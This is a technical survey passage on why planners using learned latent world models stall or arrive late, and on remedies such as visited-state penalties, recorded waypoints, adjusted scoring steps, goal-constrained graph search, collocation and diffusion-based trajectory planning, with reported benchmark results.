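Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, construct a problem in which the agent never moves, although the model predicts every outcome exactly and the search always finds the cheapest plan. The agent's state is a point $(s, s^2)$ on a parabola, and the goal is the point at $s=2$. Each action raises $s$ by any amount from 0 to 1/8, so the only route follows the curve to the goal. The cost is the squared straight-line distance between the last predicted state and the goal,

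$$D(s) = (s-2)^2 + (s^2-4)^2.$$

An agent at $s=-1.5$ is on the left arm of the parabola, and the goal is higher up on the right arm. To reach it, the agent has to go down to the bottom and up the other side. For most of the descent, the loss of height outweighs the sideways progress, so the cost rises.

| Position $s$ | −1.5 | −1 | −0.875 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
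| Cost $D(s)$ | 15.3 | 18.0 | 18.7 | 20.0 | 16.3 | 14.9 | 10.0 | 0 |

Suppose the planner looks five actions ahead. From $s=-1.5$ the agent can get no farther than $-0.875$, and every point on that stretch has a higher cost than the start. The lowest-cost plan is therefore five actions of size zero. Executing it leaves the agent where it was, so the next search returns the same plan. The same happens from every start between $-1.5$ and $-1$.

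A longer horizon helps only if it extends past the hump in the cost. The cost falls back below its starting value of 15.3 at about $s=0.59$, which is 2.09 units along the route, so the planner would have to look 17 actions ahead. If the agent starts from $s=-1$, where the cost is already 18, looking 11 actions ahead is enough. An agent that can also move backwards still fails to reach the goal, because it retreats to a local minimum of the cost at about $s=-1.71$ and stays there.

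In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) found a similar limit on 16 simulated manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. They replaced the learned model with the simulator and used the true distance of the hand and the objects to the target as the cost. With a lookahead of five steps, the planner's success rate was 92% for targets five steps ahead and 41% for targets 20 steps ahead. With the learned model, the success rate for targets 20 steps ahead was 40%, so better predictions would hardly have raised it.

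Detours probably explain only part of that drop, since the distance to the target fell almost steadily along the expert demonstrations. When the target was far beyond the lookahead, good and poor plans ended at similar distances from it, so the planner could hardly distinguish them. On complete tasks, which took the expert 16 to 53 steps, a single plan with a short lookahead succeeded in 23% of episodes. Replanning raised this to 30%, and looking as far ahead as the goal raised it to 47%. A lookahead of 30 steps takes six times as much computation as one of five, unless the designer reduces the number of candidate plans.

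### Why replanning leaves the agent where it is

A planner usually chooses its actions from the current latent, the goal latent and some random numbers. What the agent has already tried has no influence on the choice. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering*, show what this implies for an agent in a latent trap, a region where the planner keeps choosing plans that stay inside. Let $q$ be the highest probability, over all states in the region, that one search leads the agent out. The probability that the agent is still inside after $n$ searches is then at least

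$$(1-q)^n.$$

However long the agent has been in the trap, its chance of leaving at the next search is at most $q$. If $q$ is 2%, the agent has at least a 36% chance of still being there after 50 searches. On the parabola, $q$ is zero, so the agent never leaves.

Drawing more samples changes $q$ but does not give the planner a memory. It may even lower $q$, because the lowest-cost plans inside a trap are those that stay there. On the parabola, an imperfect search would sometimes return a small step forward by mistake, whereas a perfect search never does. In experiments by Zhao's group, more samples did raise success, but they required a lot of computation.

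### Penalising states the agent has visited

Their remedy is to record the latents of states that the agent has actually visited in the current episode and to raise the cost of plans that end near them. With $C_0$ for the ordinary distance cost and $\hat z$ for a plan's last predicted latent, the new cost is

$$C = C_0 + \lambda\,\bar C\,\rho(\hat z), \qquad \rho(\hat z) = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\hat z-m_k\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

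Here $m_1,\dots,m_K$ are the $K$ visited latents nearest to $\hat z$, and $\sigma$ sets how far the penalty extends. The factor $\bar C$ is the average cost of the current candidates, which keeps the penalty in proportion when latent distances differ in scale between models. While the agent stays in the trap, the record covers more and more of it, until a plan that leaves has the lowest cost. The method needs no training and adds less than 1% to the planning time.

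Zhao and colleagues tested it with LeWM and with H-JEPA, a three-level model in which plans at the upper levels set subgoals for the levels below. Each figure comes from 150 episodes.

| Task | LeWM | LeWM with penalty | H-JEPA | H-JEPA with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 19.3% | 30.0% | 66.0% | 73.3% |
| Four rooms | 41.3% | 62.7% | 92.7% | 97.3% |
| PushT | 40.0% | 54.7% | 10.0% | 21.3% |
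| Cube | 26.7% | 39.3% | 50.0% | 64.0% |

In seven of the eight cases, adding the penalty did at least as well as using four times as many samples, and it took at most 1.5 times the original computation. Part of the gain comes from tuning, because the settings differed from case to case. A single setting shared across cases still raised success in seven of them, but only two of those gains were statistically significant. The clearest results came from DINO-WM with a CEM planner, for which the researchers fixed the settings in advance. Its success rate rose from 44.7% to 100% on long maze tasks and from 75.3% to 94.7% on long Wall tasks.

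The benefit depends on recording real states. When the record held the predicted end points of earlier plans instead, success was about the same as without the penalty. A random cost of the same size often made results worse. The researchers also replayed failed LeWM episodes to a point deep inside a trap, then continued from that same state with each cost. In the four-room task, the agent reached the goal in 20% of cases with the ordinary cost, 38% with the penalty and 5% with the random cost.

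Escaping a dead end takes time because the agent adds at most one latent to the record per search. In AntMaze with LeWM, leaving a deep dead end took a median of 53 steps. The common TwoRoom setup allows only two searches per episode, so the penalty could have almost no effect there. The penalty also applies near the goal, so it can push the agent away from a goal it has nearly reached, although this happened in only one of 100 AntMaze episodes with H-JEPA. If the weight $\lambda$ is much too large, avoiding past states outweighs approaching the goal. At 32 times the default weight, success in the four-room task was 20.7%, half the rate without the penalty.

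### Waypoints from recorded trajectories

A designer can also give the agent a nearer target instead of repelling it from where it has been. On the parabola, six waypoints are enough, at $s = -7/8, -1/4, 3/8, 1, 13/8$ and $2$. The agent can reach each waypoint from the one before it in five actions, and a plan that ends exactly on the waypoint has zero cost. The planner that never moved now reaches the goal after six searches, using the same model, search method and kind of distance.

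Liu and colleagues take such waypoints from the recordings that the model was trained on. Their method, Anchored Planning, works as follows.

1. Encode the current image and the goal image.
2. Find a stretch of recording that begins like the current image and ends like the goal. The stretch has to be as long as the number of steps that should still remain.
3. Take the frame five steps after the beginning of that stretch as the waypoint.
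4. Search for five actions whose predicted outcome is closest to the waypoint, execute them, and return to step 1.

They tested it with released LeWM models on goals 100 to 150 recorded steps away, using 128 episodes per task. Both CEM planners in the table below plan five actions ahead and differ only in their target. The last column shows results for the usual LeWM planner, which plans 25 actions ahead.

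| Task | CEM, final goal | CEM, waypoints | Usual planner, final goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 7.0% | 46.9% | 15.6% |
| PushT | 2.3% | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Reacher | 25.8% | 75.8% | 66.4% |
| TwoRoom | 1.6% | 46.9% | 17.2% |
| Mean | 9.2% | 59.8% | 26.6% |

The gain over the usual planner, from 26.6% to 59.8%, is the better measure of what waypoints add in practice, because a lookahead of five actions is unusually short. More search did not make up for the lack of waypoints. Two rounds of CEM towards a waypoint did better than 30 rounds towards the final goal on every task, averaging about 30% success against 9%.

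The agent's movements fit the explanation from the parabola. On PushT, all 89 successful episodes with waypoints included a detour, meaning that the physical error rose clearly above an earlier low before the agent succeeded. Of the 125 failures with the final goal as the target, 100 ended with almost no relevant movement. In TwoRoom, only a third of the failures ended that way, and the agent often kept moving without reaching the goal.

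Much of the benefit comes from the recordings. As a control, Liu and colleagues had the agent execute the recorded actions from the best-matching stretch without any prediction. This succeeded in 83.0% of episodes on average, well above CEM with waypoints, and in 99.2% of TwoRoom episodes. Another variant takes the action blocks of the eight best matches and uses the model to select the one predicted to end closest to the waypoint. It succeeded in 83.8% of episodes. The model's contribution is clearest when the agent's position differs from the recorded one. After a random disturbance at the start of PushT, replaying actions succeeded in 18.0% of episodes and choosing among eight blocks in 47.7%.

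In step 2, the planner also uses the number of steps between the start and the goal in the original recording. A deployed agent may not have this number, and for a new goal somebody would have to estimate it.

Success also depends on how far ahead the waypoint lies. With CEM, average success was 43.0% for waypoints one step ahead, 69.9% for three, 59.8% for five and 54.1% for ten. Waypoints predicted by a learned network did nearly as well as recorded ones, at 55.7%, although the predicted ones were closer to the true next frames. A recorded waypoint is at least a state that some agent passed through on its way to a similar goal.

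### When the waypoints come from another planner

Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, compared using waypoints with improving the cost on a deceptive version of TwoRoom called Far Door. The best planner with a single latent cost reached the goal in 26.5% of episodes, even though the costs they tried included learned estimates of what lies beyond the horizon. Systems that combined waypoints with a controller for short distances reached 78.8% to 92.7%. Retrieving the nearest recording was hard to beat, as in the experiments by Liu's group. A good distance may still be possible, since the head that Li and colleagues trained on frame separations did far better on another set of difficult TwoRoom goals.

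Hierarchical planners produce their own waypoints. An upper level predicts in longer steps and searches for a plan towards the final goal, and the latents along that plan become targets for the level below. This lets the planner search further ahead, which can raise the success rate. In the results reported for H-JEPA, it succeeded in 92.7% of episodes of the four-room task and LeWM in 41.3%, both without the penalty for visited states.

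But the upper level also ranks its plans by latent distance to the goal, so it can get trapped on a larger scale. Zhao and colleagues found that a two-level planner solved 34.0% of AntMaze episodes without their penalty and 56.7% with it. The penalty would have added little if subgoals had removed the traps. On PushT, H-JEPA did much worse than LeWM. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added a level of subgoals to an unchanged LeWM model and likewise report that hierarchy does not automatically improve performance. They got better subgoals by keeping the upper level's search close to recorded sequences, which makes their planner more like one that uses recorded waypoints.

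### Putting off arrival

When the goal is near, a cost on only the last step doesn't specify when the agent should arrive. Suppose the goal is five units away, the agent could get there in a single block of actions, and the plan has five blocks. A plan that goes straight to the goal and waits has a terminal cost of zero, and so does a plan that moves one unit per block. The agent reaches the goal if it executes all of the slow plan, but if it replans after each block, every new plan again has five blocks and may cover only a fifth of the remaining distance in its first block. If this happens each time, 11% of the distance is still left after ten blocks. A penalty on squared effort would even give the slow plan a lower total cost, because equal steps need the least effort.

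Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) found this behaviour on PushT and named it "horizon-reset procrastination" in *LePlanner*. LePlanner is a neural network that drafts a plan of five blocks and revises it three times, using a frozen LeWM model to predict the outcome of each draft. The researchers trained it on recorded goals one to five blocks ahead, at first with a loss based on the distance to the goal at the end of block five. The trained network planned to be closest to the goal at block five, even when the goal was only one block away. It solved 88% of 50 test episodes when it executed whole plans, but only 52% when it replanned after every block.

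The two plans below are for a goal one block away. Each number is the squared difference between the predicted state and the goal, averaged over the latent coordinates.

| Plan | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives late | 0.090 | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Arrives at once and stays | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |

Both plans score 0.014 when the loss is computed on block five. But if the agent executes only one block, the late plan leaves it six times as far from the goal, by this measure, as the other plan does.

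To see where repeated replanning leads, Bansal and colleagues fitted a straight line to the distances before and after each replan, $D_{n+1} = cD_n + b$. Each replan removes a share $1-c$ of the distance and adds a constant $b$. The distance stops changing when $D = cD + b$, which gives the fixed point

$$D^* = \frac{b}{1-c}.$$

With the original loss, $c$ was 0.579 and $b$ was 0.041, so the distance settles at about 0.097. From the average starting distance of 0.491, it comes within 0.002 of that value in ten blocks, the usual allowance of 50 actions. Extra time should therefore make no difference, and success was indeed 50%, 48% and 50% with allowances of 50, 100 and 200 actions. The researchers did not convert latent distance into pixels, so they could only infer from the success rates that 0.097 typically lies outside the tolerance.

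Their new loss scores the plan at the moment when the recorded agent reached the goal. If that was after $q$ blocks, and $d_j$ is the predicted distance after block $j$ of $H$, the loss is

$$d_q + \frac{\lambda_h}{H-q}\sum_{j=q+1}^{H} d_j,$$

where the second term, which drops out for $q=H$, penalises leaving the goal after arrival. With $\lambda_h=0.5$, the late plan in the table scores 0.106 and the prompt one 0.022. After training with this loss, $c$ fell to 0.392 and $b$ to 0.024, which puts the fixed point at about 0.039. Success with replanning after every block rose from 52% to 94%. Moving the scored block to $q$ accounts for the whole improvement, since changing the weight of the second term had no detectable effect on success.

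A planner with waypoints can also fail if its deadline keeps moving. In Anchored Planning, the recorded stretch gets shorter as the agent advances. When Liu and colleagues kept it at its original length throughout the episode, the success rate of the variant that chooses among eight recorded blocks fell from 83.8% to 9.6%. This probably happened because the planner kept matching the agent to recordings in which the goal was still more than a hundred steps away.

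### Which step to score

LePlanner's loss requires the number of blocks to the goal. Recordings provide this number during training, but it is unavailable when a planner searches from scratch for a new goal. Such a planner can score the distance at the last step the agent will execute before replanning, or add up the distances over the whole plan. Alrasheed's group instead uses the lowest distance at any step.

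The two example plans show which rules favour reaching the goal sooner, and the parabola shows what each rule does when the route first leads away from the goal. The last column gives the lookahead at which setting off at full speed from $s=-1.5$ has a lower cost than standing still.

| What the cost counts | Late plan | Prompt plan | Actions of lookahead needed on the parabola |
|---|---|---|---|
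| Last step | 0.014 | 0.014 | 17 |
| Lowest distance at any step | 0.014 | 0.014 | 17 |
| Last step before replanning | 0.090 | 0.015 | No lookahead is enough if the agent replans after five actions |
| Sum over all steps | 0.215 | 0.072 | 25 |

Both rules that favour prompt arrival make stalling more likely. Scoring the last executed step loses any benefit of looking further ahead. Summing the cost over all steps includes the high cost of each step of a detour, so a plan with a detour must also include enough low-cost steps near the goal to offset it.

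Experiments show the same trade-off. Vesessook and Yang found that scoring the last executed step fixed planning on PushT and TwoRoom, and that running costs substantially improved results on a wider set of standard tasks. Neither change was enough on Far Door. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026), one model succeeded in 33.5% of 400 trials when the cost was the average distance over the plan, and in 8.3% when it was the distance at the last step. Bansal and colleagues' original loss apparently also contained a term for the distance along the way. When they removed it, success with frequent replanning dropped to 18%, so the term had reduced the delay even as a minor addition to the terminal cost.

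A running cost is the easiest of these remedies to try when goals are nearby and require no detours, because it needs no new training and no knowledge of the arrival time. For distant goals, it works better with waypoints, which keep the target within the horizon and shorten the detours that the sum would penalise.

### How often to replan

A designer can also avoid the delay by letting the agent finish each plan before replanning. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, CEM solved 34% of the PushT episodes when it replanned after every block of five actions and 90% when the agent executed all 25 actions first. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* reports a similar difference on PushT, with success rates of 20% and 83% for one model. Bansal's group observed late arrival directly only in its own network, so the evidence that CEM fails for the same reason is indirect.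 That explanation does fit Vesessook and Yang's finding that changing the scored step fixes the failure on PushT.

Longer intervals do not always help. On a second benchmark, SLIM, executing whole plans lowered success from 49% to 39%. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports a case in which the planner relies heavily on new observations and a wide search. It succeeded in 91% of episodes on a maze task, although the top-ranked plan at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random candidate.

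The replanning interval seems to matter less for distant goals. When Liu and colleagues let the usual LeWM planner replan after five actions instead of 25, success rose from 17.2% to 27.3% in TwoRoom and from 66.4% to 73.4% on Reacher, stayed at 7.0% on PushT and fell from 15.6% to 13.3% on Cube. When a goal is beyond the horizon, the plan that ends closest to it usually has to use every step, so replanning can do little harm through delay until the goal comes within reach.

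An agent that executes a whole plan goes longest without updating its predictions. In one PushT episode that Bansal and colleagues examined, the prediction error grew from 0.009 in the first block to 0.074 in the fifth. *AdaReP* (2026) describes a compromise in which the agent follows its plan until the observed state differs from the predicted one by more than a threshold, or until the plan runs out. As long as the predictions hold, the time at which distance is scored stays fixed, and a plan that reaches the goal only near its end still gets there.

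Running the same episodes with a short and a long replanning interval is an easy check for postponed arrival. If success on nearby goals falls sharply with frequent replanning, the designer should change the step at which distance is scored before looking for a fault in the model. With its new loss, LePlanner solved 94% of PushT episodes when it replanned after every block and 88% when it executed whole plans, a difference of three episodes in 50.

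## Making arrival a condition of the search

Scoring distance at the right step still leaves arrival as one part of a cost, which the planner can trade against effort, time or a misleading dip in the distance. A designer can instead make arrival a condition. The planner then minimises effort or time, but only among plans that end in the goal:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c(z_t,a_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_0=E(o_0), \quad z_{t+1}=P(z_t,a_t), \quad z_H=z_g.$$

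This is goal-constrained search. A plan that stands still or stops short no longer competes, however little it costs.

In the earlier example with a goal 10 units away and plans of five steps, minimizing a weighted cost made the agent stop after 3.3 units. If the plan must end at the goal, the planner can only choose how to divide the 10 units among the steps, and it chooses five equal steps, at an effort of 200. If the agent can move at most 1.5 units per step, it can travel only 7.5 units in five steps and cannot reach the goal. Minimizing the weighted cost still gives the same plan that stops at 3.3, so the plan doesn't show whether the goal is reachable. The problem that requires arrival has no solution, so a complete search ends with "no plan found".

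The difficulty is finding plans that meet the condition, because almost every action sequence that a planner might sample violates it.

### Graph search and the termination action

For tasks with finitely many states and actions, Georgiev and colleagues build the condition into the problem by adding a termination action. The agent can take this action only in a goal state, and it has zero cost and keeps the agent there permanently. If every other action has a positive cost, endless plans again have an infinite total cost, so every plan that reaches the goal has a lower total than every plan that doesn't, with no weight or bonus to tune.

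Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest routes, finds the cheapest of these plans.

1. Put the start on a list with a cost of 0.
2. Take the state with the lowest cost off the list. If it is a goal, return the route to it.
3. Otherwise, try every action from that state. Put each resulting state on the list with its total cost, unless an equally cheap route to it is already known.
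4. Go back to step 2. If the list is empty, no plan exists.

In the row of six positions where discounting made staying at the start cost less, the algorithm takes the positions off the list at costs of 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, and returns the five steps to the goal. It tries stepping left from position 0 once, but drops that step because it leads back to position 0 at a cost of 1, which is higher than the known cost of 0. If a wall blocked the way from position 3 to position 4, the list would be empty after four positions and the algorithm would stop without a plan.

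### Searching a learned model until the goal turns up

A graph search has to recognise states it has already visited, which is hard with predicted latents. Two routes to the same place usually end in slightly different vectors, so an exact comparison treats them as two places. The row above has only six positions but about a million action sequences of length 20, and a search that could not recognise a repeated position would have to follow them all. The search might also miss the goal, because it compares a latent that has accumulated errors over many predictions with the latent of a real image.

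Treating nearby latents as equal works only if the tolerance is larger than the drift and smaller than the gap between distinct places. Too large a tolerance can join the two sides of a wall, as a few connections did in the graph of You and colleagues.

Agostinelli and Soltani (2024), in *Learning Discrete World Models for Heuristic Search*, avoid the problem by making every latent state a list of zeros and ones. Their system, DeepCubeAI, encodes two small pictures of a Rubik's cube as 400 bits. The dynamics model predicts the next 400 values and rounds them, so any error below 0.5 disappears before the next prediction. Two states count as the same if all their bits match, and the search ends when a state's bits match those of the goal image.

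For the cube, Agostinelli and Soltani used 300,000 transitions from random moves as training data. They trained the encoder and the dynamics model together, because a dynamics model trained after the encoder still made mistakes. They then trained a network to estimate the number of steps between any two states, using starts and goals that they generated with the model. The search resembles Dijkstra's algorithm, but it ranks states by the number of steps taken so far plus the estimated number remaining.

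To find out how much the search contributes, they also let an agent follow the estimate alone for 100 steps, always taking the action that seemed to bring it closest to the goal.

| Puzzle | Following the estimate | Searching |
|---|---|---|
| Rubik's cube, usual goal | 0% | 100% |
| Rubik's cube, different goal each time | 0% | 99.9% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes into place) | 41.9% | 100% |
| IceSlider (sliding until something blocks the way) | 46.0% | 100% |
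| DigitJump (jumping as far as a digit indicates) | 90.0% | 100% |

Both columns use the same learned distance. When the agent follows it directly, an error can trap the agent. In the search, the distance only decides which states to try first, so errors lead to extra work and longer routes. Solutions for the cube took about six seconds each to find and averaged 22.9 moves, compared with 20.7 for the shortest possible solutions.

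Binary latents mattered more in some puzzles than in others. A continuous version of the model drifted over 10,000 steps on the Rubik's cube, but not on the other three puzzles. Planning from Pixels through Graph Search, an earlier method that compares continuous latents with a threshold, solved 97% of the same IceSlider problems and 99% of the DigitJump problems. All four puzzles have a small set of possible moves, no chance events and nothing hidden from view. Using this kind of search on a robot arm with continuous actions would first require some way to reduce them to a short list.

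### The terminal constraint in control theory

Control theory has a version of goal-constrained search for continuous states and actions. In *Optimal Infinite-Horizon Feedback Laws for a General Class of Constrained Discrete-Time Systems*, Keerthi and Gilbert (1988) analysed receding-horizon control in which every plan must end exactly at the goal. They proved that the agent approaches the goal even though it never completes a plan, because it plans again after each action.

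Let $V(x)$ be the lowest cost of any plan that leads from $x$ to the goal $g$ in $H$ steps, and assume that some action $a_g$ keeps the agent at the goal at zero cost.

1. From $x_0$, the planner finds the cheapest plan $a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}$. It ends at $g$ and costs $V(x_0)$.
2. The agent executes $a_0$, at a cost of $c(x_0,a_0)$, and reaches the predicted state $x_1$.
3. The rest of the old plan still leads to $g$, now in $H-1$ steps. Adding $a_g$ at the end makes it a plan of $H$ steps again, with a cost of $V(x_0)-c(x_0,a_0)$.
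4. The new search can therefore find a plan at least this cheap:

$$V(x_1) \le V(x_0) - c(x_0,a_0).$$

Since $V$ cannot fall below zero, the costs of all the executed steps add up to at most $V(x_0)$. If every step taken outside the goal costs at least some constant $k > 0$, the agent arrives within $V(x_0)/k$ steps. If the cost shrinks to zero as the agent approaches the goal, as squared distance does, the agent gets arbitrarily close but may never reach the goal exactly.

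The constraint alone doesn't prevent the late arrival described in the previous section, because when squared effort is the only cost, the plan still spreads the distance evenly over all its steps. Adding a fixed cost for each step spent away from the goal prevents late arrival. Shortening the horizon by one step at each replan also prevents it, and the theorem permits this. Shortening the horizon faster would leave too few steps to complete the old plan.

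Planning with a learned model violates several of the proof's assumptions.

| Assumption | With a learned model |
|---|---|
| The agent reaches the predicted state | Any prediction error breaks this, and the rest of the old plan may then miss the goal |
| The agent can stay at the goal at no cost | The model may predict a change even when nothing moves, and no action can hold a goal image that shows an object in mid-air |
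| The horizon is long enough to reach the goal | False for distant goals |
| The search finds the cheapest plan | CEM gives no such guarantee |

The last assumption is the easiest to do without. Step 4 only requires a new plan whose cost is no higher than that of the rest of the old plan, so the planner can keep the old plan as a candidate and replace it only with a lower-cost plan that also reaches the goal. The usual CEM setup discards the old plan and starts each search from fresh bell curves. Boney and colleagues warned that keeping the old plan may let the search drift further towards the model's errors.

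Small prediction errors need not ruin the argument either. Suppose that landing in a slightly different state raises the cost of the cheapest arriving plan by at most $\delta$. Then

$$V(x_1) \le V(x_0) - c(x_0,a_0) + \delta,$$

which still falls as long as the executed step costs more than $\delta$. The agent keeps approaching until its steps cost about $\delta$, so it loses precision near the goal. This holds only if an arriving plan exists from each state in which the agent actually lands. Control theorists have since found many other additions to the cost and the constraints that guarantee this kind of stability, which Scokaert, Rawlings and colleagues (2000), in *Constrained model predictive control*, survey.

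### Choosing the states as well as the actions

Planners such as CEM choose only the actions and let the model compute the states, an approach called shooting. In collocation, the planner chooses the states too, and the model's predictions become constraints between each state and the next. Rybkin, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Latent-Space Collocation*, applied this to latents in a planner called LatCo, which solves

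$$\max_{z_1,\dots,z_H,\;a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \sum_t r(z_t) \quad\text{subject to}\quad z_{t+1}=P(z_t,a_t).$$

The planner may violate the constraints at first. In one task, a robot arm has to push a thermos with a stick and earns a reward only when the thermos is in place. In plans from early in the search, the stick flies through the air by itself and pushes the thermos. As the search enforces the constraints more strictly, the plan changes until the arm picks up the stick. A shooting planner rarely finds such a plan, because few random action sequences pick up the stick. LatCo solved 37% of these problems, with large differences between training runs, and CEM solved 1%. On five simpler tasks, LatCo solved between 38% and 91%, and CEM between 13% and 31%.

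LatCo rewards success but does not fix the endpoint, so a plan that never arrives is still a valid plan. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, start from a problem that does fix it. They set the last state equal to the goal and minimise the total violation of the dynamics,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\lVert P(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad z_0=E(o_0),\quad z_H=z_g.$$

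The states in a shooting plan always match the model's predictions but may miss the goal. Requiring the planned states to reach the goal fixes this, but they may then no longer match the model's predictions. Psenka and colleagues show one such plan, in which the states run straight through a wall.

The violation can be hard to notice. The agent that can move at most 1.5 units per step and has to cover 10 units in five steps will end at least 2.5 units short. If the planned states make up the difference in one jump, the penalty is $2.5^2 = 6.25$. If they add half a unit to every step, it is $5 \times 0.5^2 = 1.25$. The squared penalty is therefore lower when an impossible jump is spread over the whole plan, where each part looks like an ordinary prediction error. To catch this, the designer can roll out the actions from the start, ignoring the planned states, and check where the rollout ends.

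With a learned model, an even smaller violation of the dynamics can make a plan appear to reach the goal. Psenka and colleagues made very slight changes to states far from the goal, and the model then predicted that doing nothing would lead straight to the goal. A collocation planner can use such states because it chooses the model's input states directly, whereas a shooting planner can only use states that the model has predicted.

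Their planner, GRASP, therefore departs from the pure form of the problem. It ignores how the predictions depend on the planned states when it computes gradients, and it rewards closeness to the goal at every predicted step. The planned states help the search explore, and GRASP adds noise to them so that the search can leave a path that runs through a wall. After every 100 iterations, it also improves the actions by ordinary gradient descent on a complete rollout, so that the final plan reaches the goal. On the pushing task PushT, with goals 40 steps away, success was 59.0% with these rollouts and 1.6% without them.

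| Steps to the goal (PushT) | CEM | Gradient descent | LatCo | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4% | 51.0% | 15.0% | 59.0% |
| 50 | 30.2% | 37.6% | 4.2% | 43.4% |
| 60 | 7.2% | 16.4% | 2.0% | 26.2% |
| 80 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 10.4% |

GRASP was also fast, with a median of 15 seconds for its successful plans at 50 steps, compared with 96 seconds for CEM. For goals 10 to 30 steps away, CEM did at least as well as GRASP in all nine comparisons. LatCo, which comes closest to solving the fixed-endpoint problem directly, had the weakest results. All these figures are based on arrival in the learned model, so they compare how well the planners search but don't measure how many of the plans would work in the simulator.

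### Filling in a path between fixed ends

A planner can also learn what complete trajectories look like and generate one that starts at the current state and ends at the goal. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, trained a model called Diffuser to remove noise from recorded trajectories. Each trajectory is a table with one column per step, which holds the state and action at that step. To make a plan, Diffuser fills the table with random noise and removes the noise over many rounds. After each round, it overwrites the first state with the agent's current state and the last with the goal. The columns in between gradually adjust to fit these fixed states, as when an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture.

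In three mazes, Diffuser scored between 114 and 123, where 100 is the score of a reference expert. MPPI scored between 5 and 33, even though it used the true dynamics. Better predictions would not have helped MPPI, because its problem was finding a route. Diffuser did equally well when the goal changed in every episode. But when Janner and colleagues used Diffuser only as a dynamics model for conventional planners such as MPPI, the results were no better than random.

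Diffuser doesn't check whether the planned actions lead to the planned states. Sampling always produces a path, even to a goal in a sealed room, so it can never end with "no plan found". As with GRASP, a designer would have to roll out the actions in a separate model or a simulator to find out whether they reach the goal.

In *Planning as Descent*, Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2025) train a network to give each latent trajectory a score, called its energy, which should be low if the trajectory is physically plausible and leads to the goal. They do not fix the trajectory's endpoint. Instead, the network takes as input the goal and a target for how soon the agent should reach it.

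1. It starts 768 trajectories from random noise, each with its own target time.
2. It adjusts each one twice to lower its energy.
3. It keeps the five with the lowest energy and picks one of them at random, with a preference for early arrival.
4. A separate network works out which action leads from one latent of the chosen trajectory to the next.

The method doesn't force the last latent to equal the goal, so arrival depends on how well the network has learned to score it. On a task with a robot arm and a single cube, the method succeeded in 95% of episodes when trained on skilled but narrow demonstrations, compared with 68% for the best competing method. With noisy, more varied data, it succeeded in 98% and the best competitor in 99%. None of the competitors plans towards a fixed endpoint, so the comparison can't show whether a fixed endpoint would have helped.

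### Constraint, penalty or multiplier

Graph search accepts only plans that reach the goal. CEM can come close to this if the designer changes how it ranks candidates. Those that end in the goal rank first, ordered by effort, and the rest follow, ordered by distance to the goal. Distance then guides the search as it does in DeepCubeAI, and a candidate that misses the goal cannot make up for it with lower effort. If the best candidate at the end still misses the goal, the planner returns no plan.

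Gradient-based planners need a smooth objective, so they usually turn the condition into a penalty. In the example with a goal 10 units away, the effort of moving a distance $x$ adds $2x^2$ to the cost. With a penalty of $w(10-x)^2$, the plan stops $20/(w+2)$ units short of the goal. The planner can narrow this gap by solving the problem repeatedly with increasing weights $w$, but when the weight is very large, tiny changes in the actions outweigh everything else and the search becomes slow or unstable.

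A multiplier avoids the large weights. The planner adds a term $\lambda(10-x)$ to the cost, with $\lambda$ starting at 0, and raises $\lambda$ by $2w$ times the remaining gap after each solution.

| Round | Growing penalty: weight | Gap | Multiplier, weight fixed at 10: $\lambda$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.20 | 33.3 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 38.9 | 0.05 |

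The multiplier settles at 40, which is the effort needed to cover the last unit of distance. A constant penalty would need a weight of about 430 to match the gap in round 3. If the agent can't get past 7.5, the gap stays at 2.5 and $\lambda$ keeps growing by 50 every round. A multiplier that keeps growing is therefore a sign that the goal may be out of reach, although a search stuck in a local minimum causes the same pattern.

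LatCo applies multipliers to the dynamics instead of to arrival. Adding the violation to the multiplier worked but converged slowly, so Rybkin and colleagues scale each change to the multiplier's current size. The multiplier rises by 46% in one update when the squared violation is 100 times the permitted amount, and falls by 46% when there is no violation. On a button-pressing task, LatCo succeeded in 55% of trials with multipliers and 40% with a constant weight. When the multipliers started at large values, which rules out flying sticks from the beginning, it succeeded in 38%. This is only one task, but the result suggests that strict constraints at the start of a search can prevent it from finding successful plans.

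### Goals out of reach and goals never matched exactly

A search that finds no plan proves the goal unreachable only if the search is complete and the model is correct. Dijkstra's algorithm is complete on a finite graph. A sampling planner may miss a plan by chance, and the Rubik's cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, too many for any search to exhaust. The one cube that DeepCubeAI failed to solve did have a solution. The search did not recognise the goal, possibly because the model predicted a bit's value wrongly and rounding could not correct it.

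When a planner finds no plan and the goal may just be far away, the designer can extend the horizon or set waypoints. If the agent has to act in the meantime, it can head for the reachable state closest to the goal. The system should label this plan as a fallback so that nobody counts it as a solution.

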